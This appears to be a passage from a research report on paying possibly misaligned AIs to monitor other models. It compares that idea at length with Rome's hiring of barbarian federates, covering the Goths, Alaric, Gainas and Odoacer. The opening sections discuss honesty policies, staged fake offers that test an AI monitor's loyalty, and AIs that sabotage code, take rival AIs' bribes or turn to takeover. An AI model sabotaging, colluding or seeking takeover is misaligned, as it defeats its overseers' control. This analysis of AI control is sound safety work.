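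An honesty policy deals with false evidence. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Finnveden, makes three tentative proposals. The first is that companies never deceive an AI about deals or test it with fake offers that resemble them. The deals this should cover include paying an AI to monitor other models that may be misaligned.

The second proposal is a phrase that everyone may know but only the company can use. The company would announce the phrase publicly, so that models learned it in training, and would tell them only the truth in any message containing the phrase. Software would remove the phrase from anything customers typed. The company could still use invented scenarios in other experiments, as long as it left the phrase out. Outsiders might try to persuade a model that some other phrase was the real one, so the company would have to train its models to reject fake phrases.

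Under the third proposal, the company would compensate an AI that harmed its own interests by helping, particularly if someone had deceived it. This again applies the no-regret rule. An AI that believes the promise can treat every offer as genuine, because the company will compensate it even if the offer was a test.

These rules would still let an employer test its defender's loyalty. Redwood Research considers it acceptable to stage opportunities for misconduct to check whether an AI is keeping its side of a deal, as long as the company also treats the AI fairly. It would allow fake offers that appear to come from criminals or foreign adversaries. A monitor that had met many fakes would have more reason to distrust a real bribe, and perhaps a rival AI's offer too. The employer's own offers would stay credible only if the monitor could reliably tell them apart from the staged ones.

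The foundation and the honesty policy are both meant to support promises that may take decades to keep. Some researchers who study deals with AIs now think this gets the priorities wrong. They agree that commitment is a serious obstacle but think it is easier to manage than Finnveden and Redwood Research expect, partly because a company can avoid it by choosing deals that both sides can complete within days. In such a deal, the AI reveals something engineers can check at once, and the company pays in a form it cannot take back, such as a donation or computing time that the AI uses immediately.

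They also doubt that a small group of people can honestly promise much more. An AI company has no authority over the resources of future generations, and a government might object to private negotiations with a system known to be misaligned. The company could also go bankrupt or lose its lead. If companies make grand promises they can't keep, AIs may come to trust their modest ones less.

This argument is persuasive for buying reports, since engineers can examine sabotaged code. Forethought also expects AIs to readily believe promises of small payments, because they will know that the sums are trivial to the people promising them. Each completed deal would add to a public record that later models could learn from, though a company that keeps its word over $4,000 has not shown that it would over $1 billion.

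Short deals are less suitable for AI monitors, because most of their work cannot be checked within days and an AI that has already received its money has nothing in escrow to lose. An employer could pay immediately for each piece of evidence that proves true and defer most of the pay for routine monitoring. It would then need the AI's long-term trust only for the deferred pay.

The most ambitious remedy is to change the law. Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts and own property, so that they have less reason to turn to violence. An AI that could sue would not have to rely on its employer's goodwill, and it would have an interest in preserving the courts that protected it. But these rights would protect AIs only as far as people were willing to enforce them, and a company cannot grant them by itself. Legislators seem unlikely to act while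 most of the public sees little danger from AI.

Ownership also conflicts with the precaution, proposed in *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, of denying AIs free control of anything useful in a takeover. An AI that can spend money as it likes can rent computers or hire people. A foundation is a compromise because the AI has a claim to the money but humans control the spending.

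### Whether pay is owed in any case

None of this depends on whether AIs have experiences. But Pan told Transformer that there would be another reason to pay AIs if they were moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake, because people would care about AIs getting some of what they want. Finnveden argues that treating such AIs purely as property would be wrong, and that honest pay, ideally with the option to refuse the work, would greatly improve the situation.

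The moral and strategic reasons for paying an AI can conflict. Pay secures loyalty because the employer can withhold it. If an AI's interests count and a few cents would satisfy them, it may be wrong to withhold that money even from an AI that refuses to inform on others. Yet an AI that receives everything it wants unconditionally has nothing to gain by working as a defender. An employer could meet an AI's basic interests in all cases and offer more for service. The employer would then have less to bargain with, and very little if the AI's wants are modest.

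How much to pay also depends on whether the payment is a bargain or a matter of fairness. The terms of a bargain reflect what each side could do to the other, so a more dangerous AI gets better terms. Fair pay would depend on what the AI contributed or what it gave up to do the work. An AI that reported sabotage out of decency, with no thought of rebelling, would have the weakest bargaining position, though perhaps the strongest moral claim to be paid.

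However, treating AIs fairly could make deals easier in some ways. An AI may have absorbed human ideas about fairness from its training data, including that someone held as property is entitled to deceive the owner, and that it is wrong to deceive someone who makes a sincere offer. Such an AI might respond more to decent treatment than to the size of the payment. People who support AI rights would also have their own reasons to insist that a company keep its word, which would make the company's promises more believable.

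The moral problem remains for AIs that are too weak or too easily deceived to threaten anyone. A company would have little to fear from cheating them, and they would be the least able to detect it.

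## What Rome bought from its federates, and what followed

Unlike an AI too weak to threaten anyone, Rome's federates were armed and could join its enemies, so Rome could lose an army by breaking a promise to them. When both sides kept the agreement, Rome gained soldiers it badly needed in exchange for some land, grain or money.

Nearly all the evidence comes from Roman writers, and the two who tell most of the story had opposite aims. The priest Orosius, in *Histories against the Pagans*, argued that disasters had been just as terrible before the world became Christian. Zosimus, in *New History*, written at least half a century later, blamed Rome's misfortunes on its neglect of the old gods. They are more trustworthy where they agree, since neither man's religion can explain the agreement.

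### What a foedus was

In the early Republic, Rome's federates were cities and tribes obliged by treaty (*foedus*) to help defend it, although their people were not Roman citizens. Rome's Italian allies fought its wars on such terms for generations but received only a limited share of the benefits. In 91 BC many of them rebelled. Rome fought them, but in 90 BC it also passed a law giving citizenship to allied communities that would accept it. Some people in Naples and Heraclea preferred their old treaties, but in time Rome's allies in Italy became Roman citizens.

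Under the emperors, the word also came to cover client kingdoms and frontier peoples that received benefits in return for military help. In 358 the emperor Julian let a group of Franks keep land in a depopulated part of northern Gaul, where they passed on intelligence and acted as a buffer. According to Orosius, the Vandals, Alans and Suebi who crossed the Rhine nearly fifty years later had to overcome Franks first, so at least some Franks were still defending the frontier.

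From the late fourth century, "federates" increasingly meant the armed groups introduced earlier, which now lived inside the empire. Rome gave them land, grain or money, and often gave their leaders a Roman military rank. By the sixth century the meaning had changed again. The federates of the eastern army were now regular professional units that included Romans, and hired outsiders were called *symmachoi*.

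### The treaty of 382

The Goths who made the best-known of these bargains had entered the empire as refugees. In 376 the Huns drove large numbers of them to the Danube, and the emperor Valens, who wanted cheap soldiers, let one group cross. Roman officials were supposed to feed them until they received land, but sold much of the food. Starving families sold their children into slavery for dog meat. As tension rose, the local commander invited the Gothic leaders to dinner and killed their attendants.

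Orosius considered these Goths heretics and had little sympathy for them, yet he blames the war that followed on a Roman general's greed. He also says Valens had admitted them without a treaty. Even so, Rome had promised them food and land, and its officials failed them before they rebelled. In 378, at Adrianople in Thrace, the Goths killed Valens and destroyed about two-thirds of his army.

His successor in the east, Theodosius, could not defeat them either. In 380 his new army fell apart when many Romans deserted and its non-Roman soldiers went over to the Goths. The two sides made peace in October 382. In the usual modern account, the Goths recognised the emperor's authority and received land near the lower Danube, where they lived together under their own laws. In return they supplied recruits, and whole contingents for major wars.

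The text of the treaty has not survived, and historians disagree about what it contained. Themistius, an orator who promoted imperial policy, praised the peace in a speech. He doubted that Rome could have destroyed the Goths, and asked whether it would have been better "to fill Thrace with corpses or with farmers". He expected them to become Romans in time, as the Galatians of Asia Minor had. In his account they would farm or fight as the emperor wished. This makes them sound more like subjects than self-governing allies, but he was presenting a compromise as a victory. Orosius also says that the Goths submitted, because they admired Theodosius's courage and kindness.

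The historian Peter Heather thinks that the Goths kept a good deal of independence under the treaty of 382, and that Rome's propaganda hid how much it had conceded. If he is right, Rome agreed to keep a semi-independent army inside its own borders. Other historians, including Guy Halsall, suspect that modern scholars have read later events back into the treaty. If so, Alaric, who led the Gothic revolt of 395, probably assembled his following after the treaty from men who had fought in Roman campaigns. The revolt would then owe less to the treaty and more to Rome's treatment of its soldiers.

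### The Frigidus

Theodosius used the Goths against other Romans as well as against outsiders. In 394 he marched west to overthrow Eugenius, a usurper whom the general Arbogast had made emperor. The armies met at the river Frigidus, on the eastern approaches to Italy. Orosius reports that Theodosius sent 10,000 Goths ahead and that Arbogast's men killed all of them. Theodosius won the battle, and Orosius wrote of the dead Goths that "the loss of these was certainly a gain and their defeat a victory".

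The figure is hearsay, as Orosius admits, and nothing proves that Theodosius meant the Goths to die. But Orosius's remark shows that at least one Roman thought the empire was better off without its defenders. A defender who suspects his employer of thinking this way has little reason to expect promised pay, so *q* in the loyalty condition is low. The surviving Goths went home with grounds for that suspicion, twelve years after the treaty that had brought them into Roman service.

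### Alaric and the sack of Rome

Alaric had led Gothic troops in this campaign. Theodosius died in January 395, leaving the east to his son Arcadius and the west to a younger son, Honorius. Alaric rebelled the same year. Zosimus says that Alaric resented commanding only barbarians. The losses at the Frigidus may have made it easier for him to find followers, but the complaint Zosimus reports is about Alaric's own career, and Rome seems to have broken no promise to him.

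Zosimus also claims that Rufinus, the chief minister in the east, secretly encouraged Alaric to plunder Greece, and that the Roman garrison at Thermopylae let him through. His account of these years is unreliable. He says Alaric spared Athens because he saw the goddess Minerva walking on its walls. *Appendix Additional Notes by the Editor*, which accompanies Edward Gibbon's history of Rome's decline, points out that Zosimus also reverses the order of two expeditions that Stilicho, the western commander, made against Alaric. On the first, in 395, Stilicho had caught up with Alaric in Thessaly, but the rivalry between the two Roman courts saved Alaric when Arcadius ordered Stilicho to leave.

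A few years later the eastern court made peace by giving Alaric a high command in Illyricum, a region of the western Balkans that both courts claimed. He could now take weapons for his men from Roman arsenals. He had won a better position by rebelling than he had by serving loyally.

Zosimus is more useful for the years that followed. He switched sources partway through his fifth book, according to *Zosimus, New History 5* on the ancient history website Livius. One sign is that he starts calling the river Ister the Danube. Scholars identify the new source as Olympiodorus, who lived through much of the period.

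Stilicho next hired Alaric to help him seize Illyricum from the eastern empire. Alaric waited in Epirus, in north-western Greece, but the campaign never took place, partly because a usurper named Constantine had taken control of Gaul. Alaric then moved to the borders of Italy and asked to be paid for his time and travel. Most senators wanted to fight him, but Stilicho pressed them into paying. One senator, Lampadius, protested that this was "not a peace, but a bond of servitude", then took refuge in a church. Modern accounts usually put the payment at 4,000 pounds of gold, though the 1814 English translation of Zosimus gives 3,000 pounds of silver.

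In August 408 Honorius had Stilicho executed. Roman soldiers in Italy then murdered the wives and children of barbarian troops who were serving Rome. Zosimus says that more than 30,000 of these troops joined Alaric as a result, outraged that the Romans had broken sworn promises.

Alaric still preferred a settlement, and Zosimus records what he asked for:

| Date | Alaric's terms | Result |
|---|---|---|
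| Autumn 408 | A modest sum and an exchange of hostages, after which he would withdraw to Pannonia, roughly western Hungary | Honorius refused |
| Late 408, while besieging Rome | 5,000 pounds of gold, 30,000 pounds of silver, silk, dyed fleeces, pepper and noble hostages, in return for an alliance | The city paid, but Honorius did not send the hostages |
| 409 | Yearly gold and grain, and several provinces near Italy for his people to live in | Honorius would consider the gold and grain, but refused him any military command |
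| Later in 409 | Two poor provinces on the Danube and as much grain as Honorius chose to give, in return for an alliance | Honorius's ministers refused because they had sworn never to make peace with him |

Alaric's last offer would have cost Rome very little. He had dropped his demands for the gold and the command, and the provinces he wanted paid little tax. Zosimus calls his demands reasonable and says Alaric marched on Rome because the court had insulted him. Zosimus disliked that court, but Orosius, who admired Honorius, also says the Goths had humbly asked for peace and somewhere to settle. Orosius blames Stilicho for refusing them both peace and open war.

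In August 410 Alaric's men broke into Rome and plundered it for three days. Orosius emphasises that they spared people who took refuge in churches and burned few buildings, which suits his argument that Christian times were no worse than pagan ones. Alaric died soon afterwards without winning a homeland. He had been a paid defender of Rome until he revolted in 395, but by 409 he was offering to return to service. Honorius's court refused his offer, though accepting it might have saved the city.

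Other outsiders were still fighting for Rome during these years. When the Gothic king Radagaisus invaded Italy with a huge army, Huns under Uldin and Goths under Sarus, both hired by Rome, helped Stilicho destroy it in 406. Sarus was therefore fighting other Goths on Rome's behalf. The size of the invading army is uncertain, since Orosius puts it at 200,000 men at least and Zosimus at 400,000.

### Gainas

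Gainas was a Goth who had become a Roman general, so he was not strictly a federate leader, although he depended heavily on barbarian troops. In 395 his soldiers killed Rufinus in front of Arcadius, as Stilicho had arranged. According to Zosimus, Gainas later decided that his rewards did not match his long service. He was particularly angry that so much money went to Eutropius, the court official who had replaced Rufinus as the most powerful man in the east.

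In 399 Tribigild, who commanded barbarian troops stationed in Phrygia, in what is now western Turkey, rebelled and ravaged the region. The court sent Gainas and another general, Leo, to stop him. Gainas let Tribigild plunder, praised his skill in reports to the emperor, Arcadius, and sent his own barbarian troops, supposedly to help Leo. They destroyed Leo's army, and Leo died. Gainas then said that only the removal of Eutropius would satisfy the rebels, and Arcadius gave way. At a meeting near Constantinople, Gainas also made Arcadius hand over three leading politicians, then exiled them.

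In 400 Gainas brought his troops into Constantinople. Zosimus says that Gainas secretly ordered them to seize the city and then left, but ruined the plan by attacking the walls too early. The citizens fought back and killed the soldiers inside. More than 7,000 fled to a church, where the Romans tore open the roof and threw burning wood down on them.

Other outsiders finished the war. Arcadius gave the command to Fravitta, also a barbarian by birth, whose ships sank the rafts on which Gainas's men were trying to cross to Asia. Some Romans accused Fravitta of letting the survivors escape because they were his countrymen, but Arcadius made him consul. Gainas fled across the Danube, where the Hunnic leader Uldin killed him, sent his head to Constantinople, and received a reward and a treaty.

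Modern historians often doubt that Gainas plotted with Tribigild from the start. He may have been unable to put down the revolt and decided to profit from it. Zosimus could hardly have known about secret orders, and he blames the plan's failure on a hot temper that he considered natural in barbarians. Whatever Gainas first intended, he was reporting on a danger that he had an interest in prolonging, and the court had little other information.

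### Wallia's Goths and the settlement in Aquitaine

After Alaric's death, his people moved to Gaul under his brother-in-law, Athaulf. Orosius heard a man from Narbonne tell the scholar Jerome about Athaulf's ambitions. By this account, Athaulf used to say that he had wanted to replace the Roman Empire with a Gothic one, but had concluded that the Goths would never obey laws and that he should use their strength to restore Rome. The account is second-hand, and it suited Orosius. But Athaulf also had less choice by then, because Honorius's general Constantius had stopped all shipping and foreign trade and was forcing the Goths into Spain.

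The Goths killed their king Athaulf in 415, and his successor soon after. Orosius says that they then chose Wallia as king to break the peace. But a large party of Goths had recently drowned while trying to sail to Africa, and Wallia's lack of a better alternative helps to explain why he made a deal with Rome in 416. He returned Honorius's half-sister Placidia, whom the Goths had captured at Rome, and agreed to fight the Vandals, Alans and Suebi who had settled in Spain. In exchange, he received grain for his hungry people.

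According to Orosius, the kings of those peoples offered Honorius much the same bargain. They asked him to make peace with them all and let them fight one another, saying "we perish to our own loss, but we conquer for you". Orosius, writing while the war continued, was delighted with the arrangement. For a time it worked very well for Rome. By 418 Wallia's Goths had crushed the Alans and one of the two Vandal groups. But the surviving Alans joined and strengthened the remaining Vandals, and in 429 the combined people crossed to Africa, where they took some of the western empire's richest provinces.

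In 418 Constantius recalled the Goths from Spain and settled them in Aquitaine, in south-western Gaul. No surviving text gives the terms. Historians long believed that each Gothic settler took a share of a Roman landowner's estate, under rules based on those for billeting soldiers. In *Barbarians and Romans* (1980), Walter Goffart argued that the settlers instead received a share of the tax revenue from the land. This would explain why so few complaints from landowners have survived. His critics reply that later laws and histories refer explicitly to land, and that settlers needed somewhere to live and farm. The arrangement may also have differed from one settlement to another.

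Whether the Goths received land or a share of taxes affects how much power Rome kept over them. If Roman officials collected the taxes and passed on the Goths' share, they could threaten to withhold it. If the Goths owned land, Rome could take it back only with an army. The difference is smaller if the Goths collected the taxes themselves. Either way, Rome gave up income that could have paid for its own soldiers.

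The settlement lasted for two generations, with interruptions. The Goths attacked Arles in the 420s and fought a major war against Rome in the 430s. In 451 they joined the Roman general Aetius against Attila the Hun, and their king, Theoderic I, died in the battle that turned Attila back. Rome probably could not have won it without them. Attila threatened the Goths' own kingdom, so they were defending themselves as well as Rome. That made them more reliable against Attila, but it gave Rome no assurance that they would be reliable in the next war.

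Euric, who became king of the Visigoths in 466, seized much more of Gaul and, in time, much of Spain. In 475 the emperor Julius Nepos recognised his independence. The western government no longer had much to offer Euric, and it could not threaten him as Constantius had threatened Athaulf. Unlike the revolt of 376, which hunger explains, Euric's expansion cannot be traced to a single broken Roman promise. Rome had received nearly sixty years of intermittent service from the Visigoths, including help in defeating Attila, and had lost Aquitaine in the process.

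### The troops who raised Odoacer

The last western emperor in Italy fell to his own hired soldiers. Romulus, nicknamed Augustulus, was a boy, and his father Orestes ruled for him. According to Procopius' *History of the Wars, Books V and VI*, allied troops, including Sciri, Alans and Goths, demanded a third of the land of Italy. When Orestes refused, they killed him. Odoacer, a member of the imperial guard, agreed to give them the land if they put him in power. He took power in 476 and let Romulus live as a private citizen.

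The soldiers had demanded better terms, and Procopius mentions no earlier promise of land that Orestes had broken. They also risked little, because the Roman army had grown weaker as the number of barbarian troops increased, and nobody in Italy could punish them. After they defected from Orestes in 476, Odoacer met their demand with a grant of land, which according to Procopius won their firm allegiance.

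Procopius lived under Justinian, the eastern emperor who fought to take Italy back, and had reason to describe these troops as intruders who had extorted what they held. His chronology is also confused. He seems to place their alliance with Rome shortly before 476, but says that the invasions of Alaric and Attila came after it. Although he was writing some seventy years later and may have simplified a complicated arrangement, his statement that the troops received a third of the land is important evidence against Goffart, who argued that this statement too concealed a transfer of taxes.

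The eastern emperor Zeno faced a similar danger from Goths living in Thrace under a different Theoderic, who had rebelled against him. Zeno suggested that Theoderic invade Italy and rule it in Odoacer's place. Theoderic left with his people in their wagons and besieged Odoacer at Ravenna until the two agreed to share power. Theoderic then invited Odoacer to a feast and killed him. His Goths took over the land Odoacer had given to his followers.

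Zeno had got rid of a dangerous neighbour without fighting a decisive war. Procopius says that Theoderic then protected Italy from other invaders and ruled so justly that both Goths and Italians mourned him. So the change of ruler did not bring Italians a generation of plunder, but the defenders they had once employed now governed them.

### The Saxons in Britain

The simplest story of hired defenders who turn on their employer comes from Gildas, a British churchman who probably wrote in the first half of the sixth century. Roman rule in Britain had ended, and raiders from the north were attacking the island. A council and a "proud tyrant" invited Saxons from across the North Sea to fight the raiders. The first Saxons arrived in three ships and settled in the east, and more soon followed. The Britons gave them regular supplies, which kept them quiet for a time. Then the Saxons complained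 that the supplies were too small and threatened to break the treaty. They did so, and Gildas describes fire spreading across the island until it reached the western ocean.

Gildas says that the Saxons invented their grievances, but he reports only the British side. He was writing a sermon about the sins of his own people, and he presents the Saxons as God's punishment and the decision to hire them as another act of British folly. He gives no date for the invitation and does not explain how he knew what anyone had said roughly a century earlier. Later writers added the familiar names, including Hengist and Horsa for the Saxon leaders, but their additions are not independent evidence.

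Gildas uses Roman terms for a treaty and for military rations, as if the Britons had copied the way Rome paid its federates, which suggests that he knew of a real arrangement. Archaeologists have found early Germanic settlement in eastern Britain, but they cannot tell from graves and houses whether the settlers came as hired soldiers, raiders or farmers. The Britons may well have hired Saxons, and a later quarrel over supplies would be unsurprising. But the neat sequence of invitation, complaint and conquest is the least trustworthy part of the story, and it should carry much less weight than the cases of Alaric or Wallia.

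### Whether the federates brought down the western empire

Historians disagree about how far the federates caused the collapse of the western empire. Heather mainly blames pressure from outside. The Huns pushed large groups into Roman territory, where years of fighting made those groups larger and more united. Each province that Rome gave to them or lost to war paid less tax. The government could afford fewer soldiers of its own, so it depended more on the groups that had weakened it.

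Halsall thinks the main weakness lay in Roman politics. The emperors had lost their hold on the leading families of the western provinces. Rival factions fought for power and recruited outsiders to help them, and the outsiders moved into places the government no longer controlled. In his view, the groups that later became kingdoms developed largely through these Roman conflicts.

The cases support parts of both explanations. The Goths in 376 and the peoples who crossed the Rhine thirty years later arrived in numbers that no Roman faction had planned for. Orosius accuses Stilicho of inviting the Rhine invaders in order to make his son emperor, but he was repeating charges against a man the court had already disgraced. Rome also lost taxes, whether settlers received the land or its revenue.

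Yet many of the federates' most damaging acts happened during conflicts between Romans. The Goths who died at the Frigidus were fighting in a Roman civil war. Alaric survived in 395 because one imperial court would not let the other defeat him, and he later waited in Epirus to fight the eastern empire for Stilicho.

Spain's defences failed for a similar reason. Two landowning brothers, Didymus and Verinianus, had raised a force from their own slaves to hold the passes of the Pyrenees for Honorius. The usurper Constantine sent his son against them with barbarian soldiers known as Honoriaci, whom the Romans had earlier taken into service as allies. They killed the brothers and were allowed to plunder part of Spain as a reward. They then replaced the local peasants who had faithfully guarded the passes. In 409 they left the passes open to the Vandals, Alans and Suebi, and joined them. Orosius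 says they had acquired a taste for plunder and hoped to escape punishment for what they had already done.

The peasants might have failed to stop the invaders, so we cannot know how much the betrayal changed. But a Roman usurper had replaced a loyal guard with a disloyal one for his own advantage. Two years later, with the invaders settled in Spain and Athaulf's Goths still at large, Honorius decided he had to deal with his Roman rivals first.

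## The safeguards Rome used on its federates, and how each fared

Rome used safeguards beyond pay and promises. Emperors and generals broke up the groups they admitted, tried to take their weapons, kept their families within reach, controlled their food, set their leaders against one another and gave some of those leaders Roman careers. Rome also had its own army, and the other safeguards often worked only as well as that army did.

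### Dispersal and Roman officers

A group that lives together under its own chief can change sides together. So Rome usually took some of a group's men into its army and scattered everyone else in small parties wherever the emperor chose. Many of these people became laeti, outsiders who received Roman land on condition that they supplied recruits to the army. Whole families settled, so a community could go on producing soldiers for generations. The settlements answered to Roman prefects, who reported to the general commanding the emperor's own troops in Italy. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, a register of offices from about 400, still has 34 entries for such settlements, from Bayeux to Bologna, although more than two pages of entries appear to be missing.

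Historians disagree about whether laeti served in regiments of their own. A law of AD 400 mentions them alongside veterans' sons as men a general may enlist, which suggests that recruiters treated them as part of the same pool as other recruits. Adrian Goldsworthy, a historian of the Roman army, finds no evidence that soldiers of foreign origin were less reliable than Romans.

Ammianus Marcellinus, a former soldier, describes in his history *Res Gestae* a dispersal that followed a Roman victory. In 377 the general Frigeridus caught a band of Goths and Taifali who were plundering the Balkans, and killed their leader Farnobius and many of his men. The rest begged for their lives. Frigeridus spared them and sent them to farm land around Modena, Reggio and Parma in northern Italy. They had no leader left, they were far from other Goths, and they had just seen a Roman force kill many of their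 companions. The history ends in 378, too early to cover how they behaved as settlers.

Dispersal did not always prevent revolt. In the second century Marcus Aurelius settled captured tribespeople in several provinces and in Italy, where one group mutinied and briefly seized Ravenna. But the group was small, and the emperor was strong enough to expel all such settlers from Italy.

In 376 Valens gave up the safeguard of scattering settlers when he let the Goths choose Thrace as their home and stay together there. In the usual account of the treaty of 382, Theodosius gave it up again because he could not scatter people he had failed to defeat. If Halsall is right that Alaric gathered his following later, from men who had fought in Roman campaigns, the settlement mattered less, and the mistake was to let Goths serve in large bodies under Gothic leaders.

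Theodosius tried to disperse his recruits. Early in his reign he enrolled so many men from beyond the Danube that, according to Zosimus, they outnumbered his other soldiers. This worried him, so he sent some of them to Egypt in exchange for troops stationed there. The two groups met at Philadelphia, in what is now western Turkey. One of the recruits drew his sword on a trader who had asked to be paid, a fight broke out, and the soldiers from Egypt killed more than 200 of the recruits. Zosimus adds that when the soldiers from Egypt reached Macedonia, Romans and barbarians mixed freely in the camp and nobody kept a list of the soldiers' names. Theodosius had moved some of the danger to another province, but the officers of his main army no longer knew who was in it, and that army collapsed soon afterwards.

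### Disarmament on entry

In 376 Valens agreed to admit the Goths only if they came unarmed. Zosimus says that many brought their weapons anyway because the officers who crossed the Danube to fetch them were too busy satisfying their lusts and acquiring slaves to enforce the order. Ammianus, who wrote much closer to the events, describes columns of armed men spreading through the province but does not mention the order. In a note to his translation of Ammianus (1935–1940), John Rolfe suggests that Ammianus forgot it. Rolfe also blames negligent officials.

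Corruption may be only part of the explanation. Ammianus says that the officials at the crossing tried repeatedly to count the Goths and gave up, so they could hardly have searched them all. Valens also wanted soldiers, and some officers may have seen little point in confiscating weapons that the recruits would soon need.

Hunger then gave the Goths a reason to use the weapons they still had. Ammianus reports that the Roman commanders, Lupicinus and Maximus, kept the Goths waiting near the river to go on trading them dogs for slaves, some of whom were the sons of chieftains. The Goths began to mutter that the Romans were forcing them into disloyalty.

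Ammianus writes that Lupicinus feared a revolt and sent soldiers to march the Goths inland. This left too few men and boats to guard the Danube, and the Greuthungi, a second Gothic people whom Valens had refused to admit, crossed on makeshift craft. When the first group reached Marcianople, Lupicinus kept them out of the town, where they wanted to buy food. Fighting broke out, and the Goths killed many soldiers and stripped the bodies. They soon beat Lupicinus in open battle and took more weapons from his dead. A thorough search for weapons at the river would have delayed this, but it could not have kept a starving people disarmed for long among soldiers too weak to stop them.

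Disarmament also conflicted with the purpose of hiring federates, who were no use to Rome without weapons. It made sense for farmers and for groups in transit, but an emperor who wanted an army of Goths had to restrain them some other way.

### Hostages and families within reach

A hostage gives the other side something to lose. On the night of the fighting at Marcianople, Lupicinus could have kept a very valuable one, the Gothic leader Fritigern, who was dining with him inside the town. Fritigern said that he alone could calm the crowd, which believed its leaders were dead. Lupicinus let him go, and Fritigern rode off to start the war.

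Valens may have taken other hostages already. In Zosimus's version, he sent large numbers of Gothic children to the eastern provinces as a guarantee of their parents' loyalty. An officer named Julius brought them up in separate towns so that they could not band together when they were older. When they grew up, they heard what had happened to their people in Thrace and secretly planned to attack the towns in revenge. Julius consulted the Senate at Constantinople, then announced that the emperor would give the young Goths money and land. They gathered in the marketplaces to collect it, and soldiers on the roofs killed them with spears and stones.

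This cannot be right as it stands, since small children who crossed the Danube in 376 were not grown men two or three years later. In Ammianus's simpler account, Julius sent secret letters after the defeat at Adrianople in 378 to the commanders of the cities and camps where Goths were stationed. The commanders drew the Goths into the suburbs by promising them overdue pay, and killed them all on the same day. The commanders were all Romans, which Ammianus calls rare at the time, so no Gothic officer could warn the men.

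Ammianus calls Julius's plan prudent and says it saved the eastern provinces. He may well be right about the immediate danger. An earlier, clumsier attempt had gone badly. Ammianus also records that soon after the revolt began, the Romans ordered a Gothic garrison in their service at Adrianople to leave. The Goths politely asked for travel money, food and two days to prepare. The chief magistrate, angry that somebody had plundered his villa, armed the townspeople and threatened the garrison. The Goths fought back and joined Fritigern. Julius avoided this outcome by acting secretly against men who were already scattered.

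However, the killing achieved nothing as a use of hostages. The Goths in Thrace had been at war with Rome since 376, so having relatives in the east had not restrained them, and killing those relatives removed any chance that it would. The Romans had also lured the victims with a false promise of pay, which gave every other Goth in their service a reason to doubt the next promise. That doubt did not stop the Goths of Thrace from making peace four years later.

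The massacre of 408 did far more damage. Many of the barbarian troops in Italy had wives and children living in its cities, and in his last days Stilicho tried to use this to control them. Zosimus says he told the cities where the families lived not to let any barbarian soldiers in. Within days Stilicho was dead, and Roman soldiers, apparently on an agreed signal, massacred the women and children. According to Zosimus, this drove some 30,000 men to join Alaric.

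The loyalty condition from earlier in this report shows why the killing had this effect. Let L be the value a soldier places on his family's lives, r the chance that Romans will kill them if he rebels, and k the chance that they will do so if he stays loyal. He stays loyal if:

P·C + (r − k)·L > d·T

How strongly the threat deters him depends on the difference between r and k. If he thinks his family has a 90% chance of dying if he rebels (r) and a 5% chance if he doesn't (k), he expects to lose 0.85·L by rebelling, in addition to his pay. The soldiers in Italy had not rebelled when the Romans killed their families. The threat could no longer deter a soldier whose family was dead, and he now wanted revenge. A soldier whose family had survived could see that loyalty had not protected the others, so for him k had risen almost to r. Taking his family to Alaric's camp may have seemed safer than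 leaving them in a Roman city.

An employer who holds hostages has to protect them from its own side. Honorius's court either could not control its soldiers or did not try. In the autumn of 408, Alaric proposed a better arrangement, in which each side would hold two young nobles from the other. This would have given both sides a reason to keep the peace, but Honorius refused.

### Control of food

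The Romans could starve a wandering army without surrounding it, because a people on the move cannot grow crops. In 377 they tried this against the Goths in the Balkans. Ammianus reports that they moved everything edible into fortified cities, which the Goths could not take, and then blocked the mountain passes. The plan failed when the Goths won over some Huns and Alans with the prospect of plunder, and the Roman commander withdrew his outnumbered men from the passes.

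The same method worked against Gainas in 400. When he turned on Thrace after losing Constantinople, the people, who had learned from earlier invasions, had already brought their crops and cattle inside their walls and left him, as Zosimus puts it, nothing but grass. Gainas moved to the Gallipoli peninsula. Because he ran short of food there too, he put his men on rafts to reach Asia before he had any proper ships, and he lost his army in the sea battle that followed.

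Constantius withheld food most successfully, against Alaric's Goths in Gaul and Spain. His blockade of the coast of southern Gaul, which began in 414, helped push them into Spain. The Vandals, Alans and Suebi already there had grain to sell, but at ruinous prices. Olympiodorus says the Vandals mocked the Goths for paying a gold coin for less than a third of a pint of grain.

In 416 Wallia came to terms with Rome in return for grain, which Olympiodorus puts at 600,000 measures. If these were *modii* and an adult ate about four a month, a usual soldier's ration, the grain would have fed some 12,500 people for a year. In 376 the Goths on the Danube had obeyed Rome and received only dog meat, and their hunger led to a revolt. In 416, however, the Goths could end their hunger by making an agreement, and Rome delivered what it had promised.

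Constantius also had advantages that earlier commanders had lacked. His fleet controlled the sea, the Goths had failed to cross to Africa, and his army could keep them from returning to richer land. *The Aquitanian Settlement of the Goths* (2015), an article in the journal *Phoenix*, considers whether the treaty with Wallia already provided in some way for the future as well as for Placidia's return. If it did, hunger may have brought Wallia to negotiate while the prospect of something better kept him loyal. But two years later, the settlement in Aquitaine gave the Goths farms or a share of the taxes in one of the most fertile parts of Gaul, and Rome could no longer starve them by blockading the coast.

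Federates could also cut off Rome's food. In 408 Alaric seized the Tiber and kept grain ships from reaching the city. Rome cut its daily ration to a half and then to a third, disease followed, and the senators paid him to leave.

### Rival leaders and rival groups

Theodosius courted Gothic leaders individually, giving them presents and inviting them to his own table. Zosimus says that one of these leaders, Eriulf, wanted the Goths to break the oaths they had sworn on entering Roman service, while another, Fravitta, insisted on keeping them. They had argued about this for some time before Theodosius found out at a banquet, usually dated to about 391, where they drank too much and quarrelled openly. He ended the party, and on the way out Fravitta drew his sword and killed Eriulf. Eriulf's soldiers would have killed Fravitta if the emperor's guards had not stepped in.

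The killing removed a man who favoured revolt, but Theodosius had not planned it and learned of the dispute almost by chance. Fravitta also lost much of his support among the Goths. He became more loyal to the emperor partly because he had fewer places to go. This made him a safer general but reduced his influence on other Goths.

Nine years later Fravitta defeated Gainas with the backing of a Roman emperor and a Roman fleet. His fast warships had bronze rams, while Gainas's men stood on rafts that they could not steer. Gainas had already lost thousands of men in Constantinople, and Fravitta had spent the waiting time drilling soldiers who had grown idle. Zosimus admired Fravitta as a fellow worshipper of the old gods, so his praise is somewhat suspect, but the victory is not in doubt.

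The rivalries that kept the hired troops from uniting against Rome also kept them from protecting Stilicho, the one Roman general most of them trusted. In August 408, while his barbarian commanders were debating how to respond to the mutiny against his supporters, one of them, Sarus, attacked Stilicho's camp at night and killed his Hunnic bodyguards in their sleep. Stilicho had to flee to Ravenna, where Honorius's men arrested him.

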